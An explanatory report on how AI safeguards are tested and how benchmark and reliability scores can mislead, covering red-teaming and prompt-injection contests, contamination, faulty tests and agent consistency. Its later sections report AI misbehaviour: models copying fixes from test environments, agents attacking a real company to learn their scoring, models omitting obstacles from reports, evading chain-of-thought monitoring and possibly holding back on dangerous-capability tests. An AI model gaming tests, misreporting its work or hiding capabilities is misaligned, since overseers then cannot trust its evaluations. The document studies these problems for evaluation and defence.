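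In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat their safeguards reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI tried combinations of publicly documented attacks on four models under identical conditions. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held throughout a search that cost over $14,000.

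FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". The search made 1,500 attempts on each model. If none succeeded, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.2% of real attacks work, but only if real attacks were random draws from the same collection. A determined attacker looks for approaches the testers didn't think of, and testing known attacks can't rule those out.

Repeated attempts also favour the attacker, who needs to succeed only once (as in pass@k), while the defence has to hold every time (as in pass^k). If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 139 attempts has a better than even chance of getting through. At 8.5%, it takes eight attempts. Blocking 99.5% of attacks may therefore not be enough for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day, if many of them contain attacks.

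### What attackers found in the contests

NIST considers public contests a unique way to see how secure AI systems are against people who keep developing new attacks. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one of the largest, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covered 22 models and 44 realistic scenarios. The attackers' goals were to get an agent to reveal secrets, put a harmful aim ahead of its safety instructions, give out information it should withhold, or use its tools for something forbidden.

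The organisers also counted how often the models refused harmless requests, because an agent could block every attack by refusing everything, which would make it useless. The Safety Index run by Artificial Analysis includes a similar check, using both harmful and legitimate requests.

More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Attackers beat every model at least once in every category, and 12.7% of attacks succeeded on average. Zou gives a lower rate for what appears to be the same contest, one violation in every 25 chats. The first rate would imply roughly 490,000 attempts and the second about 1.5 million chats, so the two rates must measure different things. Comparing contests therefore requires knowing what counted as an attempt in each.

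A later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, counted an attack as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Hidden attacks are more worrying because a user who notices a strange payment can still call the bank. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them worked, about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

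These contests are better evidence that a weakness exists than of how often real attackers exploit it. Contestants had the time and encouragement to try hundreds of approaches, and in one round they could see the agents' instructions and the scoring criteria, which real attackers usually can't. But the prizes were modest. Forbes describes a security engineer who took part in more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges over almost a year and earned $10,000. A criminal gang or a government could spend far more on a single target.

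### Are newer models harder to attack?

The average attack success rate fell from 12.7% in the first contest to about 3% in the injection contest, but this isn't evidence of progress because the contests used different models, goals and rules. Many attacks that would have counted in the first contest would have failed in the second because the user might have noticed them.

Gray Swan reports that about 7% of submissions succeeded in another later round, where each attack had to work in every test case set for it. For example, an attack with an independent 50% chance of working in each of three cases would succeed half the time if it were tested on one case, but only 12.5% of the time if it had to work in all three. The stricter rule would cut the success rate by three quarters without making the model any less vulnerable.

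Replaying old attacks on a new model doesn't reliably show whether it is safer. Suppose a team collects 1,000 attacks that beat last year's model and finds that only 300 of them beat this year's. Zou reports that only 15% to 50% of attacks on one model also work on another, so one might expect 150 to 500 successes even if the new model were no safer.

A fair comparison would give the same attackers the old and new models at the same time, with the same tools and number of attempts, and without telling them which model was which. A series of contests can't provide this if the rules change each time, but the Frontier Hazard Tracker could provide part of it if Gray Swan keeps older models on it and changes the attacks for all of them together.

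Without such a comparison, we can't assume that resistance improves by itself. In Ren and colleagues' study, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Kolter says that today's agents are much better at watching for prompt injections, but according to iAfrica, he warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated too. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

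### What companies do with the results

Forbes reports that Gray Swan trained two commercial products on the attacks people submitted to the contests. Shade continuously searches AI systems for weaknesses, while Cygnal monitors a model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful answers or forbidden actions. Cygnal may make its customers safer even if the underlying model is as vulnerable as before. Microsoft's image generators also gained much of their protection from filters around the model.

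It is less clear what the sponsors changed in their own models. Forbes counts 11 system cards (the documents companies publish with new models) that mention Gray Swan, so the laboratories evidently use its tests before release. They also keep paying for more tests, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a new $300,000 challenge with leading laboratories in October 2026. But readers can't tell from a mention in a system card whether a company trained its model on the attacks, added a filter or did nothing.

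Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the most encouraging case. It resisted prompt injection better than an earlier model in most of Google's test scenarios, and Gray Swan, an outside tester, then found it the most resistant of the models on its tracker. These tests don't show how much of that resistance came from training on attacks that testers had found, and how much came from Argon's greater ability or other safeguards.

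FAR.AI tested whether a user could get dangerous help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas Argon's result concerns prompt injection, in which someone else attacks the user. A model can become much better at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page without becoming any better at refusing dangerous requests from its user. Argon's result therefore doesn't show that the weakness FAR.AI found has been fixed.

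Nvidia and Microsoft want to connect tests and training more closely. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools that Nvidia announced on 1 December. It combines an agreed list of risks, tests for them, and further training to correct the problems the tests find. This could help most with open-weight models, which were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones on Gray Swan's tracker. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the original company's filters, so any protection has to be in the model itself or come from whoever runs it. But if the training and the tests are based on the same list of risks, a better score won't show whether the model has also become safer against risks that aren't on the list.

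The clearest recent example of a safety test changing a model comes from OpenAI's internal testing. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. The test worked because OpenAI could compare the new models with an older one and act on the result before release.

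## How can a score rise when the model has not improved?

A model's score can rise because its developer published the luckiest of many results, because the training data included the test questions, or because someone corrected the answer key or changed the test conditions. Some models also find the answers during a test, or behave better because they recognise that they are being tested.

### Publishing the best of many results

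Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard based on users' votes. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings that work much like the Elo ratings in Game Arena, so a model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data on about two million of these contests and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site under anonymous labels, then published a score only for the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. The study found no such versions from university laboratories.

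Suppose Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good. Their measured scores would still have differed, because each score depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. The standard error is the typical size of this random difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, then on average:

highest of 27 scores = true score + 2.0 × standard error

With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the highest score would be about 13 points too high. A model that really was 13 points better than another would win only 52% of the votes against it, a difference no user would notice. But leaderboard ratings are so close together that 13 points can move a model up several places. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the operators, it scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

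LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the margins of error of those two scores overlap. Chance alone often produces a 17-point difference, but a company that can publish the 1069 and withdraw the 1052 benefits from such differences. LMArena puts the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to what the formula suggests, and says it disappears as new users vote.

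The two sides disagree more about larger gains. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a simulation, and in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. It also argues that they confused picking a lucky version with picking one that voters really prefer, which a good test should help a company to do. The objection is sound, because gains of 50 or 100 points are plausible only if the versions are really different, and new votes wouldn't remove those gains.

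Voters may prefer a version of a model that is no more reliable. Meta entered one version of Llama 4 Maverick, which came second on the leaderboard, but released a different version to the public. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the public version later ranked 32nd. The entered version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, and the leaderboard's operators complained that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters. When they adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the entered version fell only to fifth place, so those features probably explain just part of the gap. The difference in rank also exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models have almost the same rating.

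Maverick did much worse at understanding long stories. On texts of 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), it answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that chose Maverick because it ranked second would have been disappointed with its performance on long contracts.

Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. The Decoder's article on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, notes that he had barely been involved with the company's language models for years, so he may not have seen this himself.

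Companies can also train on the requests that people type into the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. The operators object that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as the judge, so the gain with human voters could be smaller. The researchers also have a stake in the dispute, since several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

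### Questions the model has already seen

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and counted 13.8% as contaminated, meaning that the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions so that each described its subject indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the rewritten ones.

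We would expect a fall of that size if models had memorised the original wording, but the study is weak evidence that they had. An indirect description can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, so the harness may have parsed its answers incorrectly. The results by subject also give a different average fall, 11.5 points. Reddy and Karmakar's estimate that contamination added 4 points to accuracy isn't a measurement, because they multiplied accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

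The evidence is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a test made from 500 real faults in open-source software. The model receives a description of each fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the repair. The faults and their original repairs are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

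All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced a repair from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identification number, produced the description and the repair, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them to the other models, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't. A comment is very unlikely to be guessed word for word, so the material was almost certainly in the models' training data.

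This doesn't show how much their scores had risen as a result, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly specify. The model's chain of thought shows it recalling that the software's makers had added such a setting around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up about 6% of the test, and in the six months before the audit the best score rose by about the same amount, from 74.9% to 80.9% (30 tasks). Memory could therefore add as much to a score as half a year of apparent progress, although GPT-5.2 may have worked out some of the 31 repairs for itself, and earlier models may have remembered some too.

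All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer model trained on more recent web text has had more chances to see old test questions, but it has less need to recall the answers if it can solve the tasks without them. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, a similar but more recent test, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from it from memory.

### Faulty questions and corrected answers

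Faulty questions usually lower scores, but a model that has seen the answer key can still score points on them, so a test with many faulty questions rewards memorization more than a sound test does.

To find out how common such faults were, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. For example, one hidden test passes only if the programmer has named a new function "get_annotation". In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three.

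OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such problems, and three experts had checked every task. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since a model usually passes those.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers counted 249. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

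This time the audit also found tests that were too lenient. The agents reported them in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Lenient tests matter most for reliability because they give a model full marks for an incomplete repair that a customer would later have to finish.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks except the lenient ones were impossible, no model could score above about 77%. The best model must therefore have met some requirements it was not told about. It could have inferred some of them from the surrounding code, which is a useful programming skill, or it could have known or found the answers.

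Correcting a test can also raise scores. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 2,500 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. It accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test than on the original. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they scored 30 to 40 points higher. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about a quarter of the test.

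The higher scores are probably closer to the models' real ability. However, the researchers used models to check answers and suggest repairs, which may have drawn some corrections towards the answers models tend to give. The researchers also work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Whichever version is better, a company could report a gain of 7 to 10 points between two equally good models by comparing the old model's score on the original test with the new model's score on the revised one.

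### The same model under different test conditions

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get very different scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, compared the settings, harnesses and services that testers use. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that differences in these make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The figures in the first five rows below come from The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, and the last row comes from the magazine's report on Llama 4.

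| What changed | Model | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt and randomness setting | One model | GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80% |
| Part of the harness that runs the agent | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Part of the harness that runs the agent | Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 | GPQA Diamond | Below 40% to about 80% |
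| Connection to the model | A MiniMax model | τ-bench | 23 points |
| Answer formats that the grader accepts | Llama 4 Scout | Artificial Analysis index | 36 to 43 |

The harness matters most for agents, which depend on its tools. If a company tests its new model with an improved harness and compares the result with its old model's score from last year, several points of the gain can come from the harness alone. Customers who use the new harness get a better product, but the company should not credit the whole gain to the model.

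Most of the very low scores for models run through hosting companies are caused by software errors. Some services cut off long answers, return empty ones or ignore the tester's settings. Epoch AI found that these errors affect newly released models most, when people are most eager to compare them. A model's score may then rise weeks later only because the host has fixed its software.

A score can also rise because the tester leaves out tasks that won't run on its computers. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solves 350 tasks, its score is 70% if the tester counts the missing 23 as failures, but 73.4% if the tester leaves them out.

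A change in grading rules can matter just as much. Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers that began "The best answer is". Once it accepted them, Llama 4 Scout gained seven points on its main index and Llama 4 Maverick gained one. The new score describes Scout better, because a user would have understood its answers all along, but the model itself had not changed.

### Models that find the answers or recognise the test

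Some test harnesses give the model access to the answers. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, attracted a lot of attention by beating much larger rivals on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that the test environment contained the software's complete history, including later changes. The model had read the fixes there. This is reward hacking, though a carelessly built harness made it possible.

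Artificial Analysis found something similar in SWE-Bench Pro. Some models had copied solutions from the history of the software they were meant to repair, so in June 2026 the company replaced the test in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. Once the index dropped the test on which it scored lowest, Codex's total rose from 65 to 76 points, although the agent had not improved, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to criticise SWE-Bench Pro, but Artificial Analysis had already decided to drop the test for its own reasons.

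Some models exploit such openings much more often than others, as the cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker show. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked a real company during a test, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

OpenAI's documents suggest that cheating may become harder to detect. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quotes, reports that both models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they describe their work. If a grader relies on the model's account, such an omission can turn a partial failure into a pass. Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. OpenAI lists a model altering the code or results of an evaluation as a possible threat, but does not present this as something Astra did.

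Evaluation awareness can improve a score even when a model answers every question honestly. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of its tests, it will break the rule in 4% of all its tests. If its successor recognises 80% but otherwise behaves the same way, it will break the rule in only 1%. The measured rate falls by three quarters, but the rate in ordinary tasks is still 5%.

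Google and OpenAI report growing signs of evaluation awareness, mostly remarks in the model's chain of thought. But a model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and thezvi believes GPT-6 Astra already did. If so, researchers who count only the remarks will underestimate how often models recognise tests.

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities and holds back looks safer than it is, because a low score on such a test is reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Of two outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that Astra noticed some of the tests and made less effort on them. Ordinary differences between the tests could also explain the results, and OpenAI does not report that Astra held back on purpose.

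### Why some older benchmarks held up well

Researchers worried about misleading scores long before chatbots. For years, thousands of teams tuned image-recognition programs against the same test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. If this tuning had gradually fitted the programs to those photographs, the programs should have done badly on new ones, and the scores of the top-ranked programs should have fallen the most.

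In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning had inflated scores on the benchmark. They collected new photographs, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of models stayed almost the same, and gains on the old photographs came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder and that tuning had done little to inflate the scores.

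In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked at more than a hundred Kaggle contests. In most of them, entrants' scores on the public leaderboard were close to their scores on the hidden test that decided the final ranking. If entrants had fitted their programs to the public leaderboard, their scores should have dropped on the hidden test.

These are good reasons not to dismiss a benchmark just because many people have used it for a long time. They probably apply to ordinary trial and error with language models. If a company tries 20 training methods and keeps the one with the highest score, most of a large gain should be real.

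But neither study tested what happens when the answers are in the training data. ImageNet teams trained their programs on one set of pictures and tested them on another. Companies train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test, its answers and discussions of both. OpenAI's audit shows that this has happened. The models might still rank in the same order if they had all seen the same questions equally often, but companies choose and filter their training data differently.

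Chance affects scores more on smaller tests. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 photographs, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the same accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so picking the best of many versions inflates the score by about ten times as much.

Finally, both studies compared old data with new data of the same kind. In Facebook's deepfake contest, detectors also did well on new clips that Facebook had made, but failed on videos from the internet. If a ranking stays stable on new exam questions, we can trust the exam more, but we learn less about how models would do on work that doesn't resemble an exam.

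### Which remedies help?

Singh and colleagues mainly propose that the Arena leaderboard permanently publish every result, including those of unreleased versions. They also suggest limiting private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Full disclosure would let readers see that a score was the best of 27 and discount it. A company could still pay its own raters to compare 27 versions and enter only the winner, but that version's score would not benefit from luck in earlier votes on the site.

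The operators chose a milder solution. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its rules as of April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or will soon be able to use. A company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same version, and Arena removes the model if the company doesn't, which addresses the worst part of the Llama 4 episode. If a company tested a model before release, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove it if the old votes still count. An equal number of new votes would then only halve a 13-point advantage, while counting only votes cast after the release would remove it.

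Private sets are the most direct protection against contamination, but outsiders can't audit them. Engineers found the missing function name and the extra space in the coding tests because they could read the tasks. A private or double-blind test with as many faults could reject correct work for years without anyone noticing. It also matters who has seen the questions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test run by Epoch AI. Organisers should therefore disclose who paid for a test and who has access to its questions, even if they keep the questions secret.

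Fresh questions avoid some of these problems. A model can't have memorised a question that someone wrote after its training ended, and the organisers can publish the questions afterwards for others to check. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, as they were for ImageNet, so someone has to test an older model on them too before anyone can claim progress. Writing them is also expensive. OpenAI points to GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work, and concedes that this takes a lot of resources. A company can also still tune a model to the judges' taste. Llama 4's long, cheerful answers won votes on Arena even though users typed new requests every day.

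Rewording old questions takes less work, but the test needs a control, so researchers could also reword some questions that the models can't have seen. If accuracy fell by 10 points on the old questions and by 3 on the unseen ones, about 3 points of the fall would come from harder wording, and the other 7 would suggest memorisation. The cause may not matter much to a buyer, because a model that fails a question when someone rewords it is unreliable either way. The question families in *Humanity's First Exam* are therefore useful even if no model has memorised anything.

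Outside testers can run every model with the same harness and settings, so no company can choose the conditions that suit it best. Epoch AI, for example, compares developers' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs. Outsiders also make mistakes, as Artificial Analysis did when it rejected Scout's answers. They may use a faulty hosting service or miss a setting that a model needs. They also change their methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organisation substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a later score may be higher partly for that reason. Outside testers usually can't see a model's training data either, so they can't rule out contamination.

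Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a model can recognise a private, fresh or reworded test, whoever runs it. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, but a model that gets better at spotting small differences may still recognise the test. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use is the more dependable check.

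## Are models more reliable in use than they were?

Newer models tend to break fewer rules and state their confidence more accurately than older ones. On some tasks, the strongest models are also much more consistent from one attempt to the next. Models have improved less at recognizing which of their own answers are wrong. Outside benchmarks, reviewers still found serious faults in a large share of what models produced.

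### How the Princeton study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues, who proposed the four dimensions of reliability, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest came out in early 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, limited to the 26 tasks without known errors.

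Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then tested the agents on five rewordings of each request, written by GPT-4o. In other runs, tools and logins had a 20% chance of failing, or data arrived in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and a model judge checked whether the agent had broken a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount.

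Lower scores on reworded requests may exaggerate how fragile some agents are, because some rewordings may also change the task. In one published example, a passenger with three checked bags becomes a passenger with "a few bags", three in total, which could change the correct booking. An agent that books differently as a result might be reading carefully.

The researchers also had to stop agents from finding the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, describes three leaks on GAIA. Agents could open a folder that held a file with the correct answer, the names of other folders showed which benchmark the agents were taking, and some agents went straight to websites that had copied the answers. The team removed the answers from the file, disguised the folder names and blocked the common copies.

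An agent that looks up the answer every time seems accurate and consistent, so these leaks could have inflated both scores. The team also repaired faults that had lowered agents' scores, such as missing software that had made them fail every task with an Excel file. It is therefore hard to say whether the repairs made GAIA easier or harder overall.

### The corrected consistency score

The study's final version also corrects its main measure of consistency. Suppose an agent gets a task right in a share p of its runs. The variance of its results is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The score compares the variance with that maximum:

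consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

This gives 0.8², or 0.64, for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time also gets 0.64, and one that always fails gets 1.

The first version divided an estimate of the variance by p(1 − p) instead of by 0.25. With five runs, that estimate is always a quarter larger than p(1 − p), so any mixture of successes and failures produced a score of −0.25, which the formula replaced with 0. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored 0, the same as one that succeeded in two or three. The corrected formula gives it 0.36. Four readers told the researchers about the mistake.

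*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's introduction to the first version, reported consistency scores from 30% to 75%. Those scores, calculated before the correction, were the shares of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The tracker's current scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, but the difference is not evidence of progress, because the new formula gives partial credit where the old one gave none.

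Five runs also make unsteady agents look a little better than they are. If an agent really has a chance p of success on each run, its average score over n runs will be:

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n

With five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of its true value of 0, and one with a 90% chance of success will score about 0.71. More runs would bring both scores closer to their true values.

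### Which dimensions improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The tracker's scores for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents show how uneven the differences are:

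| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Telling successes from failures (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 67% | 99% |

Calibration and safety improved most. The least accurate agent broke a rule in a third of its tasks, while the six agents with the highest overall reliability did so in 1% to 6% of theirs. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach on τ-bench. Serious breaches were rare, but they could still be expensive because a customer-service agent handles thousands of requests.

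Better calibration hasn't given users much better warning of mistakes. The most accurate agent's stated confidence still differed from its actual success rate by about 20 points on average. Its confidence was also barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54). Recent models got better at separating them on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest got worse.

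A later study by an overlapping group, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), had five OpenAI models repeatedly rerun the code behind published research. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. Their confidence was lower when they had met more errors along the way, although the number of errors was unrelated to whether they eventually succeeded.

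If every agent in that study had reported exactly 32.1% confidence, the Princeton predictability score would have been about 0.56. If they had all reported 93%, the score would have been about 0.93, but users would still not have known which results to check. A company could therefore raise this score a lot just by teaching its model to report its usual success rate.

Consistency changed little. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents chose similar kinds of action on each run, but the order varied more. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the mix of actions scored between 0.77 and 0.90 and their order between 0.58 and 0.78. This variation makes agents harder to audit, because a reviewer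 who has approved one run can't assume that the next will follow the same steps.

Most agents handled broken tools and new data formats well, but some lost up to a quarter of their accuracy when a request was reworded.

### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how one compares their different scales. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by 63 points and reliability by only 0.16, equivalent to 16 points, so accuracy improves about four times as much. But reliability started much closer to its maximum. The gap to a perfect score shrinks by 76% for accuracy and 52% for reliability, and by that measure accuracy improves only about one and a half times as much.

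The consistency formula can also hide progress. If an agent's success rate on every task rises steadily from 10% to 90%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0 when the success rate reaches 50%, then climbs back to 0.64. Comparing only the start and the end would show a large gain in accuracy and none in consistency, although customers would notice the improvement.

The overall reliability score also partly reflects accuracy. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and about four fifths of the difference between the two agents in the table comes from predictability, which rises when a model makes fewer mistakes. Some of the modest rise in reliability may therefore be due to the rise in accuracy.

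Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. They calculated that if the trend in the first version of their paper continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they would stop worrying about how an agent fails only once its accuracy reached between 99.9% and 99.999%.

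The researchers chose their measures before running the experiments, so they can't have picked the ones that showed the least progress. But the gap between the two trend lines still depends on the choice of scale. The individual measures are stronger evidence, because an AUROC of 0.54 is poor regardless of the trend.

### Evidence that stronger models are steadier

Two studies from late 2026 found much larger gains in consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents records from 90 breakdowns in online services and asked which component had caused each one. In one case, a shop's cart reports errors because it can't reach the inventory service, so the right answer is the inventory service, even though it reports no errors itself.

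They ran two OpenAI models three times each, the mid-tier GPT-6 Luna and the newer, stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. With two agent harnesses, the share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna. But Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases in some runs and not in others, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. Sol solved more than three quarters of cases in all three runs, while Luna solved about half. Sol's gain came mostly from succeeding every time on cases that Luna solved only sometimes.

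On the Princeton scale, a case solved in one or two of three runs scores (1/3)², or 0.11, and a case solved in all three or in none scores 1. Luna's consistency is about 0.70. Sol's is about 0.93, higher than the best Princeton agent's 0.87, but part of that lead comes from using three runs instead of five, which raises the scores of inconsistent agents.

A single test is also less trustworthy when a model's scores vary between runs. With OpenAI's Codex harness, Luna's accuracy was 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs, so a team that ran each candidate once could easily have chosen the wrong one. Sol's three runs with the same harness were about a point apart.

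CausalDS, the test of causal reasoning by Leban and colleagues, gives similar evidence for some models. In many of its right-or-wrong tasks, the model must judge whether the data can show a cause at all. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. On the right-or-wrong tasks, Astra's pass@k and pass^k stayed close together and nearly flat as k increased, so repeating a task barely changed its success. For GLM and Qwen, the two measures were far apart by five attempts.

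The harder of the benchmark's two exams allows a comparison of older and newer models from the same companies. It has 97 right-or-wrong tasks, and each model took it three times:

| Older and newer model | Solved at least once | Solved every time | Solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6 Astra | 90.7% → 94.8% | 63.9% → 86.6% | 26.8% → 8.2% |
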